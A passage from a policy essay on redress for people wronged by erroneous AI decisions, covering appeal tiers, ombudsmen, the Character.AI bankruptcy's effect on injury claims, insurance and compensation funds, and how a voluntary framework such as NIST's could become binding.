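
- Informal correction fixes inaccurate documents or public information about a system.
- Output contestation gives a person a review of a particular output and the data behind it. Joan would start here.
- Use contestation lets people object when a city uses a system for something it never approved, and request a pause.
- A system-level challenge lets people or groups trigger an audit, a new approval process or a review of whether to withdraw the system when harm is systematic.

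The last tier would let Joan's neighbours challenge the record matching without each having to prove a loss. But none of the tiers includes payment. Mushkani's proposal covers AI that helps cities plan streets and public spaces, where a wrong output seldom costs one person a known sum. A related paper, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), says its street-rating tool is not authorised for decisions about individuals. A framework for benefits would have to add compensation, fixed time limits and a definition of "systematic".

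*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) offers more detailed standards for appeals. Time limits should be short and public, and silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers should have guaranteed access to the record, including information about the model where the decision depends on it. They should answer every substantial point, and people should be able to take the case to an outside body. A public register would list appeals, outcomes and any rule changes that followed.

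If silence does not count as a refusal, the framework has to specify what happens instead. The Dutch recovery organisation missed most of its court-ordered deadlines despite financial penalties, so a fine may not be enough. Restarting Joan's benefit on day eleven would help her directly and give the agency a reason to decide sooner, though the same rule would also pay some people who are not entitled to the benefit.

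Abiri is mainly concerned with whether people accept an organisation's right to decide, rather than whether its decisions are correct, so auditors should check the estimated number of uncorrected errors as well as these standards.

The outside body could be an ombudsman. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommended that the government explore creating one for AI, because redress can be "costly and unrealistic" even where legal safeguards exist. The ombudsman would help people resolve complaints, direct others to the right regulator and report on the harms people experience, according to the institute's description quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

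This would suit Joan, who may not know whether the agency or the provider made the mistake. It would also give auditors a list of complaints to compare with the agency's log. However, the institute only proposed exploring the idea. An ombudsman without the power to order payment would still depend on the organisation's cooperation.

### When the responsible company cannot pay

Even a good appeal process is of little use if the company that owes compensation cannot pay it. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Those claims concern dangerous conversations more than factual errors, but the difficulty of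 collecting compensation is the same.

Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists winning bids of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

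It is hard to tell what the families might receive, even though the bids look close to the debts. US bankruptcy law generally puts secured lenders and the costs of the case ahead of unsecured claims, such as those for injury. For example, if $45 million in cash came in, $25 million went to creditors with priority, and the remaining claims totaled $200 million, each person would get 10 cents for every dollar owed.

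The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale generally does not take on the old company's liabilities, and people with claims seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. Objections to the sale were due by 18 November, 13 days after the company posted the notice on its blog and six days before bids were due. Bankruptcy courts also set a deadline for claiming money. People who do not yet know that they were harmed are the most likely to miss both deadlines, and a lookback two years later might find them when no money is left.

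Evidence can be lost in a sale too. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and Washington, DC. The company now says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. This protects their privacy, but their chats may also be evidence in the families' lawsuits. A framework could require an independent custodian to keep a sealed copy of such records.

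The companies that do the most harm may be the least able to pay for it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists potential liabilities from lawsuits among the causes of Character.AI's cash shortage. A framework therefore has to secure money for redress before harm occurs.

The easiest rule is that the deployer pays first and then recovers what it can from the provider. Joan would get her $2,000 from the agency, which would bear the risk that the provider had closed. This rule would not help Character.AI's users, who dealt with the provider directly. Such a provider could put money in a trust that its other creditors cannot reach.

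A framework could also require liability insurance. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI to carry it, but the European Commission left this out of the liability proposal it later withdrew. Insurers may find such cover hard to price, because one faulty update can cause claims against hundreds of deployers in the same week. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a framework should require cover that continues after the insured company closes. Auditors should confirm with the insurer that the policy does not exclude AI.

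A compensation fund could pay people whose provider is bankrupt or impossible to identify. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to pay victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows but does not require governments to set up such schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Careful AI providers would object to paying for careless ones, but a levy that rose with a provider's audited error rate would be less unfair.

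### Objections

Some of these requirements would be very expensive for small deployers. A charity that decides 2,000 cases a year with the same 3% error rate wrongs about 60 people, who lose $120,000 in total. Auditing 500 cases a quarter would mean checking every case, at a cost of $600,000. Mushkani suggests matching requirements to a system's impact, but this would not help the charity, because stopping someone's rent money is serious however small the organisation is.

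Pooling the audits would help more. If 20 charities that use the same software each checked 25 cases a quarter, they would have a sample of 500 cases a quarter, and each would pay $30,000 a year. The sample could reveal a fault in the software but would probably miss a fault in one charity's data, so each charity would still need a working appeal process.

AI tools also make appeals quick to write, so an agency could receive thousands of long, unfounded ones. But the same tools could help the many people with good cases who never appeal. In the 100,000-case example, if half of the people wronged appealed instead of a tenth, appeals would correct 1,200 decisions instead of 240. The agency can limit the burden by allowing one open appeal per decision and first asking the person which fact is wrong. It can check that fact against its own records, since an AI-written appeal may contain invented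 evidence. Software could also group appeals that report the same fault and approve those that are clearly valid, but only a person should refuse one.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection than they first appear, because Joan needs the wages on her file, not the provider's code, and an independent reviewer can examine anything more in confidence. Mushkani would include contractual audit rights covering old versions of the documents and any supplier whose work is important to the system. The lowest overall grade in the assessment by Kim and colleagues is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a company could not pass by withholding information. A framework could also require the agency to decide in the claimant's favour when the provider refuses to supply the evidence.

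Lawyers may worry about keeping careful records of errors, because the records will sometimes help people sue. An organisation that looks for its mistakes may pay more than a competitor that does not, which is a good reason to require the same records from both. The law can also reduce the risk without hiding evidence. US federal courts, for example, generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. Lawmakers could similarly protect apologies and voluntary refunds, while leaving the logs available to anyone with a claim.

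Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Mushkani warns of "hollow implementation", in which a city completes every form and workshop but changes nothing about the system. Abiri has a similar concern about appeals that are only for show. Planted errors and random audits help because they measure results, but an organisation can learn to pass these checks too. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year and ask which decisions changed because of an appeal or an audit. If a busy system has had no such changes in a year, they should examine it more closely.

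### How a voluntary framework could become binding

| Method | Who enforces it | What it could give someone like Joan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The buyer | Faster corrections from the provider | Small buyers have little bargaining power |
| Safe harbour | Courts and regulators, by withholding protection | Payment, if the protection depends on it | Can take away a claim and offer nothing in return |
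| Certification | The certifier and customers | A promise that an outsider has checked | The organisation usually pays its own auditor |
| Reference in law | Regulators and courts | A right she can enforce, if the law allows it | Vague wording remains vague |

Procurement is the quickest method because a government can change its own contracts without new legislation. Mushkani's clauses include rights to logs and audits, prices for updates, and conditions for pausing or retiring a system. Joan is not a party to the contract, so she could not normally enforce it unless it expressly gave affected people that right.

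A safe harbour protects an organisation from some legal consequences if it follows a framework. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they find their own violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. The NIST profile does not require compensation. A better safe harbour would reduce fines only after the organisation had found and compensated the people harmed by its AI's incorrect outputs, and would leave their legal claims intact.

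Certification depends on organisations wanting it. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance. Demand might grow if insurers or public buyers asked for a certificate. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund their research, though the findings about incentives are not especially favourable to its business.

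Citing the framework in law has the widest reach, but it would achieve little with the AI RMF's present wording, which contains no deadlines or remedies to enforce. Lawmakers would also have to choose which version to cite. Citing version 1.0 would freeze the duties even if NIST later improved them, while citing the latest version would let NIST weaken the duties without a legislative vote. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by putting the deadline, the duty to repay and the lookback trigger in the law itself, and leaving technical details such as log formats to the framework. A government that had already used such terms in its contracts would have evidence of what they cost and which deadlines agencies could meet.
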